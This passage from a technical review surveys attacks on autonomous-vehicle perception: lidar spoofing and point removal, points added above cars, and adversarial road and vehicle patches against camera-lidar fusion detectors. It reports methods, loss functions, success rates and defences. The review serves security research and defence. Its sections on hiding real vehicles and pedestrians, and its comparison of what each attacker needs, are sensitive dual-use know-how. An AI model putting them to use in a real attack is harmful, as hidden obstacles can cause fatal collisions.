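| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 | 33.3 m |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | – |

A lidar that records many injected points isn't necessarily easy to deceive. The Horizon recorded 19,182 false points, but they were scattered at random distances and formed no object. The OS1-32's figure was low partly because Sato and colleagues had no laser that matched its unusual wavelength.

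Researchers found that only the VLP-16 let an attacker inject a precise pattern. On the VLP-32c, false points always came in pairs at the same distance. Frustum attacks don't need an exact shape, so the VLP-32c may well be vulnerable to them too.

Timing randomisation is a more serious obstacle. It moves each point along the line of sight, so the points stay inside the frustum and still match the camera image, but they no longer form a compact cluster. In the random clusters that Hallyburton and colleagues simulated, distances varied by only 0.1 metres. Even the Helios, which has the weakest randomisation in the table, would spread the points fifteen times as widely.

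To see how detectors respond to such scattered points, Sato and colleagues simulated attacks that injected a car 0 to 14 metres ahead and tested them on five lidar-only detectors trained on KITTI. Without randomisation, 80% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the detector. With randomisation, the success rates were between 16% and 34% when averaged over the lidars' different levels of randomisation. But PointPillars trained on nuScenes still reported a car every time, even with the strongest randomisation. It could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so it also accepted very poor imitations. The test counted any overlap between a detected box and the intended position as success, which favours the attacker. Even so, randomisation in the sensor may give little protection if the detector accepts weak evidence.

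The evidence on fingerprinting is harder to interpret. Sato and colleagues assumed that 100 spoofed points would get past fingerprinting and land on the intended car, and found that attacks then succeeded only 3% less often on average. But the 113 points that got through to the XT32 were only about 2% of those in the affected area. At that rate, an object with 238 points, like the car in the main frustum example, would receive about five false points. A few frustum attacks succeed with that number, but most need more.

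### Attacks on moving vehicles

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS 2025) removed one of the main limits of the earlier experiments. It lists the maximum range of the physical frustum test as 5 metres, whereas its own roadside system followed a lidar on a car driving at up to 60 km/h from as far as 110 metres away.

The team used it to inject a ghost wall ahead of a car fitted with a VLP-32c lidar. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, the lidar recorded an average of 1,016 false points when the wall was 20 to 30 metres away and 248 when it was 50 to 60 metres away. Both exceed the limit of 200 in the frustum simulation. In another test, a vehicle travelling at 15 km/h under the control of the open-source driving software Autoware stopped in front of a ghost wall and stayed there for the duration of the attack. The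 vehicle detected obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, without using a camera.

These results make a frustum attack on a moving vehicle more plausible, but do not demonstrate one. The wall had to stand in the car's path, whereas frustum points must also stay in line with another vehicle. A car 1.8 metres wide and 25 metres away covers only about 4 degrees of the victim's view, and that region moves whenever either vehicle turns or changes lanes. The injection attack still depended on a predictable scan pattern. Sato and colleagues write that randomising the timing can stop the attack, and urge manufacturers to randomise as strongly as possible.

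*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which injects points to mislead the software that locates a vehicle by lidar, also needs to know the scan pattern and may be less effective against lidars that randomise their timing or use pulse signatures. Attackers can still erase real objects from the data of many newer lidars, because erasing points requires less precision than placing them.

Resisting injected light does not fully protect a lidar. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) manipulates the sensor's output by directing electromagnetic interference at its internal components instead of using a laser. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) notes that attackers have adapted to timing fingerprints, and presents a lidar chip that chooses new random parameters for every shot. Even an attacker who knew how the defence works could not predict the next choice.

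### Recovering distance from images

Another way to defend against the frustum attack is to estimate the car's distance from the images and compare it with the lidar's. Two cameras side by side can do this by measuring disparity, the shift in an object's position between their images:

d = f·B/Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and Z is the distance to the object. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a car at 25 metres has a disparity of 14 pixels, and an object 9 metres behind it has a disparity of 10.3 pixels. A difference of nearly 4 pixels should be easy to notice. For a car at 50 metres, the same 9-metre gap changes the disparity by only about 1 pixel, so a small matching error could hide it.

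In Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022), a news release about the frustum attack, Hallyburton called stereo cameras a more reliable check, but said no software had been validated well enough to decide whether the camera and lidar data agree, or what to do if they don't. Even with good distance estimates, deciding how to respond to a disagreement remains a problem, because the disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Full protection would also require stereo cameras all around the vehicle. The release also suggests sharing data between nearby vehicles, since a physical attack is unlikely to reach many cars at once.

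*What Would Trojans Do?*, by Hallyburton and colleagues, uses single cameras instead and tests two defences against attacks on lidar. One defence, a monitor that estimates the probability that the sensors disagree, reduced the success rate of attacks that create ghost objects to below 20%.

The other defence estimates 3D positions from single images and combines them with the lidar's detections at the level of tracks. The camera then provides evidence of where an object is and how it moves, not only that there is a car somewhere along a line of sight. Hallyburton and colleagues designed this method partly to counter the frustum attack, and it reduced the rate of safety-critical incidents to below 5% for all the lidar attacks in the study. We can't tell from this result whether it is better than the monitor, which was measured by successful ghosts rather than dangerous outcomes.

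Distance estimates from a single camera are imprecise, which limits what the comparison can detect. If the estimate is typically off by 10%, the error is 2.5 metres for a car at 25 metres and 5 metres for one at 50 metres, so a ghost 9 metres behind the car is much easier to detect at the shorter distance. An attacker could keep the ghost within the error by placing it closer to the car, but detectors usually merged spoofed points very close to a car with the car itself. The defence therefore leaves the attacker fewer places to put a ghost, especially at short range.

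The attacker in this study was malicious code or hardware inside the lidar, rather than someone with a laser. It doesn't have to aim at a moving vehicle or predict when the lidar will fire, so timing randomisation offers no protection. But it can read only the lidar's data and does not know in advance where other objects are. Its false data must also pass basic checks, such as limits on the number of points and the timing of data packets. The results are encouraging for comparing distances as a defence, but they do not directly measure how well this would work against a laser attack by someone who can see the target car and move the ghost gradually. In their 2026 review, Khan and colleagues still list defences that account for consistency between sensors as a gap in the field.

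## Lidar-only attacks that hide a real vehicle

Frustum attacks sometimes make a detector miss a real car, because the spoofed points move the car's bounding box to a ghost object. Other lidar attacks are designed to hide the car. According to *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, researchers generally consider hiding real objects more dangerous than creating ghosts because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. Two studies hid vehicles from fusion detectors without changing the camera image, one by adding lidar points above a car and the other by removing the car's own points.

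### Adding points above the roof

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) attacked MVX-Net, a feature-level fusion detector. They added lidar points above the target car, in a region 3.6 metres long, 3.6 metres wide and 1 metre high. The car's own lidar points stayed in the data, so both sensors still recorded the car.

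The attack was simulated, but three constraints kept the points within reach of a real spoofer:

- A lidar usually records only the strongest echo of each pulse, so each laser ray could hold at most one point.
- Every point had to lie at one of the fixed vertical angles at which the lidar's lasers fire.
- The points had to fall within a narrow horizontal range, because spoofers can generally cover only about 10 degrees. The region above the car is that wide at about 20 metres, so for nearer cars the limit would leave only part of it available.

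The attacker picks the angles of the points at random and then changes only their distances, sliding each point along its ray. To choose the distances, the attacker minimises

L = Σ IoU(p*, p) · log(c)

p* is the car's true box, p is a candidate box with confidence c, and IoU is the overlap between the two boxes. The sum covers candidates whose overlap and confidence both exceed 0.1. Because log(c) falls as c approaches zero, minimising L suppresses these candidates, especially the ones that fit the car best. In this white-box attack, the attacker starts again with new random angles if the car is still detected after a set number of steps.

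On 100 randomly chosen KITTI cars, adding 20 points hid 39% and adding 200 hid 99%. The success rate rose more slowly beyond 100 points. In a test on 1,016 cars between 5 and 45 metres away, distant cars were easier to hide, which Yang and colleagues attribute to distant cars returning fewer points. By the estimate used earlier for the frustum attack, a car 15 metres away returns about 660 points, far more than 200 false ones. Cars straight ahead were also easier to hide than cars up to 30 degrees to the side, but Yang and colleagues do not explain why.

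Yang and colleagues did not compare the optimised points with random ones in the same region, so it is unclear how much the optimisation contributes. They also did not test whether the attack tolerates small errors in the points' positions. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes PLA-LiDAR, a related method that hides objects by injecting optimised points with a laser. This makes it more plausible that a real attack could produce the simulated points, but PLA-LiDAR targeted detectors that use lidar alone.

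### Making the lidar discard real returns

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that removes an object's points from the lidar data. It exploits two ordinary features of lidar systems. When several echoes arrive from one direction, the sensor usually keeps the strongest. The sensor and the driving software also discard points that appear very close to the lidar, since these often come from the vehicle's own roof or from stray reflections. The attacker creates a strong false echo that seems to come from just beside the sensor. This echo displaces the real one, and the filter then deletes the false point too, leaving no lidar points in that direction.

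The resulting gap is measured as an angle around the lidar. Cao and colleagues could reliably clear a sector of about 45 degrees indoors, with the spoofer 2.5 metres from a Velodyne VLP-16. A car 1.8 metres wide covers about 17 degrees at 6 metres and only 4 degrees at 25 metres.

They tested fusion detectors on 100 vehicles and 100 pedestrians recorded in the KITTI dataset, at distances of 6 to 28 metres. They deleted the lidar points in an increasingly wide sector around each object and left the image unchanged. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that each system still detected.

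| Width of deleted sector | Frustum ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 82 | 44 |
| 6° | 37 | 43 | 15 |
| 12° | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| 24° | 6 | 8 | 0 |

Pedestrians are narrower, and a 4-degree gap was enough to reduce their detection rate from 63–80% to 4% in all three systems. Autoware's result for vehicles is less informative than the others because Autoware missed more than half of the vehicles before the attack.

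Cao and colleagues applied the same deletions to lidar-only detectors. The average confidence for vehicles fell below the detection threshold at 6 degrees for PointPillars and at 15 degrees for Apollo's lidar network. Average confidence isn't directly comparable with a detection rate, but these results give no clear sign that the fusion detectors withstood larger deletions.

The table may overstate how completely Frustum ConvNet missed the vehicles, because it uses KITTI's strict 70% overlap criterion. When Cao and colleagues averaged over overlap thresholds from 10% to 90%, Frustum ConvNet's detection rate at 24 degrees was 29%, compared with 12% for AVOD. At most 6% of vehicles were detected at thresholds of 70% or higher, so if the thresholds were evenly spaced, the average detection rate below 70% was at least 40%. Frustum ConvNet therefore often still drew a box near the vehicle, and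 even a badly placed box might be enough to make a planner brake. Cao and colleagues do not explain what these boxes were based on.

### Why a clear image does not bring the car back

The detectors in these two studies rely on lidar for a car's distance, though each fusion design fails in its own way.

In cascaded fusion, the image detector still finds the car and marks out a frustum, but the frustum no longer contains the car's points. Qi and colleagues compute the centre of Frustum PointNet's box as

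C = C_points + ΔC₁ + ΔC₂

where C_points is the average position of the points assigned to the object and the other two terms are corrections predicted by networks. If there are no points, there is no position to correct. Frustum ConvNet depends on the points in the frustum in the same way. A confident 2D detection can therefore produce no usable 3D box.

Feature-level detectors can lose the image evidence even earlier. AVOD discards candidate boxes without lidar points, and Ku and colleagues note that later stages cannot recover an object missed at the proposal stage. *MVX-Net* (Sindagi, Zhou and Tuzel, 2019) describes a network that projects each lidar point onto the image and appends 16 image features to the point's own 7 values, so a pixel showing a car contributes nothing if no lidar point projects near it. A second version of the network attaches image features to small cells of space,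 but it was tested using only cells with lidar points. Sindagi and colleagues suggest that it could be extended to empty cells, which would reduce its dependence on lidar.

This doesn't explain why adding points works, since the car's own points remain and still carry the correct image features. The intact image may contribute to the error. Points above the roof project onto whatever appears above the car, such as sky or a building, so MVX-Net gives them features of the background. Its later layers combine features from neighbouring parts of space, which lets the false points affect the score of the car below. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation. The network's learned weights may also favour the lidar evidence, but Cao, Jaber and colleagues point out that nobody can audit such weights.

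Autoware's decision-level fusion follows a "both" rule. It projects the lidar detection into the image and confirms an object only if this detection overlaps the camera's by at least 50%. An attacker therefore does not have to remove the whole car from the lidar data. If the car is 100 pixels wide in the image and the remaining lidar points cover only 40 of them, Autoware rejects the car even though both sensors detected at least part of it. An "either" rule would keep the camera's detection, but the planner would still need a source for the car's distance.

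Accidental lidar failures show how little the image helps in other detectors. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) simulated objects that reflect too little light, such as black cars in rain. Each object in nuScenes had a 50% chance of losing all its lidar points, while the images stayed intact. The mAP of the lidar-only CenterPoint fell from 56.8% to 28.4%, exactly half, as one would expect if it found none of the affected objects. MVX-Net, which also uses the camera, fell from 61.0% to 34.0%, only 3.5 percentage points above half its original score. MVX-Net and the two other fusion detectors in the benchmark scored zero when they received no lidar data.

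A different design can do better. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) developed the detector that Cheng and colleagues call BEVFusion-PKU. Like the BEVFusion of Liu and colleagues, it has a camera branch that works without lidar points. These are its mAP scores when objects lose their points in the same way:

| Detector | Ordinary training | Further training with missing points |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion, lidar only | 34.6 | 34.6 |
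| TransFusion, camera and lidar | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 40.8 | 50.3 |

BEVFusion-PKU scored 67.9% on clean data. Its independent camera branch helped only a little until the model had trained on objects without lidar points. The same training didn't help TransFusion, which starts from lidar proposals and so has no candidate to match with the image features of a car missing from the lidar data. Both the design and the training matter, since the other BEVFusion also has an independent camera branch and its score still collapsed without lidar data.

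Fusion detectors therefore need not have this weakness. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review that traces attacks from sensor to collision, lists lidar removal as a cause of missed objects only when lidar dominates the fusion. That condition is still common. *ModalPatch* (2026) reports that current fusion detectors often perform significantly worse when a sensor is missing.

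### What the attackers need

| | Adding points | Removing points |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the detector | Parameters and outputs | None |
| Other knowledge | The lidar's laser angles | The lidar model and the type of driving software |
| Control over false points | A computed distance for each | Only the direction and a very short distance |
| Fusion detectors tested | MVX-Net | Frustum ConvNet, AVOD, Autoware |
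| Tests on fusion detectors | Simulated on KITTI | Simulated on KITTI |
| Tests with a real lidar | None | Yes, but with lidar-only processing |

Removal is the more practical attack because it needs no access to the detector and its false points don't have to form a pattern. Yang and colleagues assume a spoofer that can inject more than 200 points, each at a chosen distance. Timing randomisation in newer lidars would disrupt those distances, whereas later removal methods don't need to synchronise with the lidar, according to *Navigating Threats*. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on lidar, cites later work in which clearing a 20-degree sector removed every point from a distant vehicle.

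Cao and colleagues also tested removal outdoors, with the spoofer up to 10 metres from the lidar. When the lidar was on a car moving at about 5 km/h, their success rate for removing at least 90% of a traffic cone's points was 92.7%. The spoofer had to track the lidar, and imprecise aim left some points in place. They did not run these recordings through a fusion detector, so neither study demonstrates a physical attack on one.

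In a driving simulator, the attack made Apollo accelerate towards a stationary car or pedestrian and hit it. Collisions occurred even when the object was hidden for only 40% of the drive, because it could reappear too late for Apollo to stop. At 32 km/h, the top speed in the simulation, a vehicle braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 10 metres to stop (v²/(2a), where v is speed and a is the braking rate). The simulation assumed that the attack removed every point in the chosen sector. Cao and colleagues describe the simulated system as combining camera and lidar tracks, but do not report what the camera detected during the attack.

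Lidar data normally contain points in almost every horizontal direction, so removing a vehicle's points leaves a conspicuous gap. Cao and colleagues proposed treating any gap wider than 1 degree as a possible attack. This check correctly passed 99.98% of more than 7,480 normal KITTI scenes and detected all 3,000 simulated attacks. It also made no errors on 75 normal and 611 attacked recordings from their own lidar. When the check finds a gap, a fusion system could rely on the camera instead of the lidar in that direction. The check cannot detect attacks that add points above a car, because they leave no gap.

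## Image patches against six fusion detectors

Spoofing or erasing lidar points takes special equipment, whereas anyone with a printer can change what a camera records. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried to defeat fusion detectors by changing only the camera images. This seems harder than attacking the lidar because the camera contributes less to detection. In the scores they collected for five fusion detectors, adding the camera to a lidar-only version raised mAP on nuScenes by 0.7 to 8.8 percentage points.

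Cheng and colleagues presented this attack at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. It is designed to make a detector miss real objects. They tested it on six fusion detectors, each of which takes six camera images and a 360-degree lidar scan. Four of these were introduced earlier, namely TransFusion, DeepInteraction, BEVFusion-PKU and the BEVFusion of Liu and colleagues, here called BEVFusion-MIT. The other two are UVTR, which aligns image and lidar features in a 3D grid of small cells, and PointAugmenting, which attaches image features to the lidar points before a lidar network processes them. They also tested BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, for comparison. None of the six fusion detectors uses decision-level fusion, so the results don't cover systems such as Apollo or Autoware.

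The attacker has white-box access to the detector and knows the place or vehicle in advance. Cheng and colleagues imagine an attacker who parks at an intersection, or follows a particular car, and records it with their own camera and lidar. The attacker then computes a patch from the recordings and puts it up for other vehicles to drive past.

In a first trial, Cheng and colleagues computed an ordinary adversarial patch for a spot on the road. It hid nearby objects from BEVFusion-PKU but had no effect on DeepInteraction. The right place for the patch evidently depends on the detector, so the attack first finds which parts of the image are vulnerable.

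### Finding the vulnerable parts of an image

Optimising a separate patch for every small region of the image and comparing the damage would take far too long. Existing tools that highlight the pixels behind a detector's decision don't measure how vulnerable each region is. For a good detector they highlight cars and pedestrians, but the BEVFusion-PKU results had just shown that an attacker can also degrade detection by altering road pixels.

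Cheng and colleagues instead let one optimisation search the whole image. It builds the altered image x′ with the patch formula from the first section, but here the pattern p is as large as the image, and the mask M can take any value between 0 and 1. Where M is 0.2, for example, the altered pixel is 80% original and 20% pattern. The optimisation adjusts the pattern and the mask together to minimise

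L = MSE(f(x′, l), 0) + λ · MSE(M, 0)

where l is the unchanged lidar data, f gives the confidence scores of the detected objects, and MSE(·, 0) is the mean of the squared values. If the detector finds two objects with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the first term is (0.81 + 0.49)/2 = 0.65. It falls as the objects disappear. The second term is a penalty that grows as the mask opens, and λ, set to 1, fixes its weight.

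Opening the mask lowers the first term but raises the penalty, so the mask stays open only where the damage outweighs the penalty. Suppose, as a simplified case, that opening the mask to a value M over some region lowers the first term by a·M and adds a penalty of M². The total is lowest at M = a/2, so a region with a = 0.8 ends up with a mask value of 0.4, and one with a = 0.2 ends up with 0.1. The finished mask therefore works as a heatmap in which brighter regions have more influence on the scores. In a real network, a region's influence also depends on the pattern in other regions, so mask values are only roughly proportional to influence.

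To keep M between 0 and 1, the optimisation works with unrestricted numbers m and converts them:

M = ½ · tanh(γ·m) + ½

The tanh function flattens at both ends, which encourages mask values close to 0 or 1. Each value of m covers a block of 2 × 2 pixels. Cheng and colleagues tried larger blocks, up to 16 × 16, on two detectors and got much the same heatmaps. Each heatmap takes 2,000 optimisation steps, or about 1.2 hours on a single graphics processor.

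### Object sensitivity and global sensitivity

The heatmaps for TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and PointAugmenting were bright mainly on vehicles and pedestrians. Those for the two BEVFusion models were bright across the whole scene, including roads and walls.

Cheng and colleagues turned this difference into a rule. They average the mask over the pixels inside the boxes of detected objects, and separately over all other pixels. A detector is object-sensitive if

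average of M on objects > β · average of M on background, with β = 3

and globally sensitive otherwise. They calculate both averages over heatmaps from 10 scenes. A detector whose mask averages 0.6 on objects and 0.15 on the background has a ratio of 4 and counts as object-sensitive. With 0.6 and 0.3 the ratio is 2, and the detector counts as globally sensitive.

The rule compares regions within one detector, so it does not measure how vulnerable the detector is overall. A model that barely reacted to changes anywhere in the image could also count as globally sensitive. Cheng and colleagues do not report the ratios, so readers cannot tell how close each detector came to the threshold of 3.

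Tests with actual patches in one scene agreed with the heatmaps of two detectors, DeepInteraction and BEVFusion-PKU. Two patches of 50 × 50 pixels were computed, one for a spot on the road and the other for a spot covering two pedestrians. The road patch left DeepInteraction's AP for pedestrians unchanged but lowered BEVFusion-PKU's. The other patch sharply reduced the pedestrians' scores in both detectors. Its effect on DeepInteraction was mostly limited to the covered pedestrians, while BEVFusion-PKU also missed objects around them.

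### Computing a patch for the road or for a vehicle

The second stage fixes the position of the patch and optimises only its pattern. Cheng and colleagues call a patch on the road a scene-oriented attack, because it should hide any object near it. An object-oriented attack uses a patch on one vehicle and should hide that vehicle alone. In both cases, the optimisation looks for the pattern p that minimises

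the average over frames of MSE(f(x′, l), 0)

For a road patch, f includes the scores of all detected objects, while for a vehicle patch it includes only the target's score. The mask is now 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so there is no penalty term.

The pattern is a flat picture, but a camera sees it at an angle and from a distance. To account for this, the software first works out where each pixel of the pattern would lie in the street. Take a pattern of w by h pixels, printed W metres wide and H metres long and centred on the road d metres ahead of a camera mounted g metres above the ground. The pixel in column i and row j then lies at

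X = W·(i/w − ½), Y = g, Z = d + H·(½ − j/h)

where X is the distance to the side, Y the distance below the camera and Z the distance ahead. An attacker can also shift the patch sideways or rotate it. The software then projects each point into the image with the camera formula used for the frustum attack, so that its distance below the horizon, in pixels, is the focal length times Y/Z.

For example, suppose a road patch 2 metres wide and 2.5 metres long is centred 7 metres ahead of a camera that is 1.5 metres high and has a focal length of 700 pixels. The patch's near edge is 700 · 1.5/5.75 ≈ 183 pixels below the horizon and its far edge is 700 · 1.5/8.25 ≈ 127 pixels below it, so the patch fills only about 55 rows of the image. A board of the same size standing upright at 7 metres would fill 250 rows.

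A patch on a vehicle stands upright and moves with the vehicle. In each frame, the software takes the vehicle's distance, sideways position and angle from its 3D box, so the patch grows in the image as the vehicle comes closer.

Each optimisation step uses several recorded frames and randomly varies the patch's brightness, contrast and saturation, so the pattern has to work under all of these conditions. This is a version of expectation over transformation, which Park and colleagues had found awkward for AVOD because a rotated or resized image needs matching lidar data. Cheng and colleagues avoid this difficulty because every recorded frame comes with its own lidar scan, and changing the patch's colour doesn't require any change to the lidar data.

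Dividing the work into two stages also makes the patch usable in the physical world. An earlier method, which Cheng and colleagues adapted for comparison, optimises a rectangle's position and pattern together. It hid objects from both DeepInteraction and BEVFusion-PKU in single images. But its rectangles covered both moving objects and background, and the best position changed from frame to frame, so nobody could put up such a patch in a street.

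### A patch on the vehicle ahead

For the object-oriented attack, Cheng and colleagues used a nuScenes scene in which the recording car follows another vehicle. They computed a patch for each detector from the first half of the scene's 260 frames and tested it on the second half. Each patch was 1 metre square and covered about a ninth of the rear of the vehicle ahead. That implies a rear of about 9 square metres, which would fit a truck or bus better than a car.

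The table gives the target's average confidence score and the mAP for the other objects in the scene.

| Detector | Target's score, clean | Target's score, with patch | mAP of other objects, clean | mAP of other objects, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.921 | 0.923 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.954 | 0.955 |
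| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.965 | 0.968 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Average of the six | 0.728 | 0.156 | 0.954 | 0.955 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.578 | 0.571 |

The attack worked on all six fusion detectors. Cheng and colleagues count a box as a detection only if its score is at least 0.3, and the target's average score fell well below that for every detector. The detectors may still have found the vehicle in some frames, and Cheng and colleagues do not report the share of frames in which they missed it.

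DeepInteraction is the most surprising case because its camera input raised mAP on nuScenes by only 0.7 percentage points, from 69.2% to 69.9%, yet altering a small part of one image cut the target's score by 83%. As with AVOD, the accuracy a sensor adds on clean data is a poor guide to how much damage an attacker can do through it.

Global sensitivity did not make a detector more vulnerable to this attack. BEVFusion-MIT kept the highest score of the six, and TransFusion, which is object-sensitive, kept the lowest. TransFusion lost 89% of the target's score, about as much as BEVFormer, which uses no lidar data and lost 90%. The six fusion detectors lost 79% on average.

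In the first version of the paper, from April 2023, Cheng and colleagues also tested whether five simple ways of processing the image could stop the patch attack on DeepInteraction: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, blurring, added noise, and an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input and may remove the attacker's pattern in doing so. Stronger processing weakened the attack but also made DeepInteraction worse at detecting the target on clean data. At settings that did little harm to clean detection, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. They suggest that these methods mainly remove faint changes, whereas a patch can use colours of any strength. Reducing the number of colour levels had worked better for Park and colleagues, whose changes to the image were much fainter than a patch.

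### A patch on the road

The scene-oriented attack used a different nuScenes scene, in which the recording car waits at a traffic light while vehicles and pedestrians pass. Cheng and colleagues computed a road patch for each detector from the first 245 frames and tested it on the remaining 245. The patch measured 2 by 2.5 metres and lay 7 metres ahead of the car. The mAP covers seven classes: cars, trucks, buses, trailers, barriers, pedestrians and bicycles.

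| Detector | mAP, clean | mAP, with patch | Car AP, clean | Car AP, with patch | Pedestrian AP, clean | Pedestrian AP, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.453 | 0.136 | 0.990 | 0.242 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.538 | 0.279 | 0.989 | 0.337 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.493 | 0.494 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.459 | 0.460 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
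| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.557 | 0.558 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.467 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.417 | 0.432 | 0.650 | 0.605 |

The two globally sensitive detectors lost 57% and 38% of their mAP, and their AP fell for every class. BEVFusion-PKU's AP for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242, although the pedestrians were in plain view of both sensors and had nothing attached to them. The mAP of the other four detectors changed by at most 0.012, with UVTR's rising slightly.

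BEVFormer is evidence that depending on cameras does not by itself make a detector vulnerable to road patches. It has no other sensor, yet its mAP barely changed, and its heatmap was object-sensitive too. The two BEVFusion models must process the image in a way that lets a patch affect objects it does not touch.

### One scene for each attack

Both tables come from very small samples. The 245 test frames show a single stop at a traffic light, and consecutive frames differ little. All six fusion detectors had a clean AP of at least 0.990 for trailers, which suggests that the scene contained very few trailers and that they looked nearly the same throughout. When BEVFusion-PKU's AP for trailers fell to 0.239, it may have been repeatedly missing one parked trailer.

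Splitting the frames into two halves doesn't fully solve this problem. Pedestrians and cars moved, so the road patch had to work on some arrangements of traffic that the optimisation had not seen. The road, the buildings and the parked vehicles were the same in both halves. Likewise, the vehicle patch met new frames but the same vehicle. The tests support the claim that an attacker can prepare a patch for a known place or a known vehicle. They show much less about how often this would succeed at other intersections or on other vehicles. (Cheng and colleagues also tried the road patch in a simulator and as a physical print.)

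Zhu and colleagues attached patches to the objects in each scene of the nuScenes validation set and kept every patch the same from frame to frame, much as Cheng and colleagues did with their one vehicle. With patches 10% of an object's size, TransFusion's mAP fell from 67.2% to 58.9% and BEVFusion-MIT's from 68.5% to 49.1%. TransFusion was clearly more robust than BEVFusion-MIT here, although it had lost more of the target's score in the one-vehicle test.

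The two measures differ. Average precision depends on how a detector ranks its boxes, so a car whose score drops can still count as found if the evaluation includes low-scoring boxes. Zhu and colleagues also attacked by increasing the detector's training loss, which covers errors of every kind, instead of lowering one object's score. These differences may explain the reversed order, or the single target vehicle may be unrepresentative.

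In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of hiding one object. They inserted a virtual traffic cone into nuScenes recordings at 919 positions across 436 scenes, computing the attack on some positions and testing it on others. They modelled the cone as many small, flat, coloured discs, from which software can produce both camera images and lidar points. In one version of the attack, they changed only the discs' colours, by up to 40% of the full range, so the cone's lidar points stayed the same. For each detector, one set of colours had to work at every position.

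| Detector | Cone's score, original colours | Cone's score, altered colours | Detectable cones pushed below a score of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | 0.543 | 0.028 | 100% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.443 | 0.368 | 23% |

The result confirms, on hundreds of scenes, what Cheng and colleagues had found on one scene, that changing only an object's appearance can hide it almost completely from DeepInteraction even though the lidar still records it. BEVFusion-MIT kept 83% of the cone's score, compared with 31% of the vehicle's score in the earlier test. A coloured cone and an unrestricted patch on a vehicle are too different to compare directly, but the earlier result for BEVFusion-MIT clearly does not extend to every object.

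Cui and colleagues also altered both the surface and the colours of a cone, then gave each detector the altered data from one sensor and the original data from the other. BEVFusion-MIT's score fell to 0.241 with altered lidar data and to 0.372 with altered images, while DeepInteraction's fell to 0.366 with altered lidar data and to 0.049 with altered images. BEVFusion-MIT, the globally sensitive detector, therefore relied less on the image to recognise this object than DeepInteraction did. A detector can be globally sensitive without depending heavily on how each object looks, because global sensitivity describes where in the image an attacker can do harm.

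Changing the whole image lowers detection accuracy more than any change confined to an object. When Zhu and colleagues altered every pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, TransFusion's mAP fell to 28.3% and BEVFusion-MIT's to 7.5%. BEVFusion-MIT's larger drop is to be expected if it is sensitive to the background as well as to objects. An attacker would have to make these changes inside the vehicle's software, so a road patch remains the more practical way to exploit the background.

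### How far the image backbone explains global sensitivity

Cheng and colleagues compared the two groups' designs and found a difference in the image backbone, the network that turns the raw image into features before fusion. The object-sensitive detectors use convolutional networks, mostly from the ResNet family, while the two BEVFusion models use a Swin Transformer.

A convolutional layer computes each feature from a small neighbourhood, usually 3 × 3 pixels. A transformer uses self-attention, which lets each feature draw on other parts of the image according to learned weights. A patch on the road could therefore change the features of a pedestrian several metres away before the detector fuses the image and lidar data. The changed features would then corrupt the fused ones, as in the earlier concatenation example.

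The difference between ResNet and the Swin Transformer is one of degree. Two 3 × 3 convolutional layers in a row cover 5 × 5 pixels, and each time the network halves the resolution, later layers reach twice as far, so a deep ResNet can also carry some influence across an image. The Swin Transformer computes attention within windows that shift from layer to layer, so it too needs several layers to connect distant regions.

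The two models with a Swin Transformer backbone are also the only two of the six that fuse on a BEV map, so comparing the detectors cannot establish whether the backbone is responsible. To separate the two factors, Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet50 backbone and recomputed its heatmap. The bright regions were more concentrated on objects than before.

| | Convolutional backbone | Swin Transformer backbone |
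|---|---|---|
| **Fusion on a BEV map** | BEVFusion-MIT, retrained: heatmap more concentrated on objects | BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-PKU: globally sensitive |
| **Other fusion** | TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and PointAugmenting: object-sensitive | No detector tested |

Retraining changed the heatmap while the fusion design stayed the same, which is good evidence that the backbone matters. It is also evidence that fusing on a BEV map is not enough to make the whole image equally vulnerable. The results for two other detectors with ResNet backbones are consistent with this. BEVFormer builds a BEV map from its camera images and UVTR combines both sensors in a 3D grid, and neither was vulnerable to a patch on the road.

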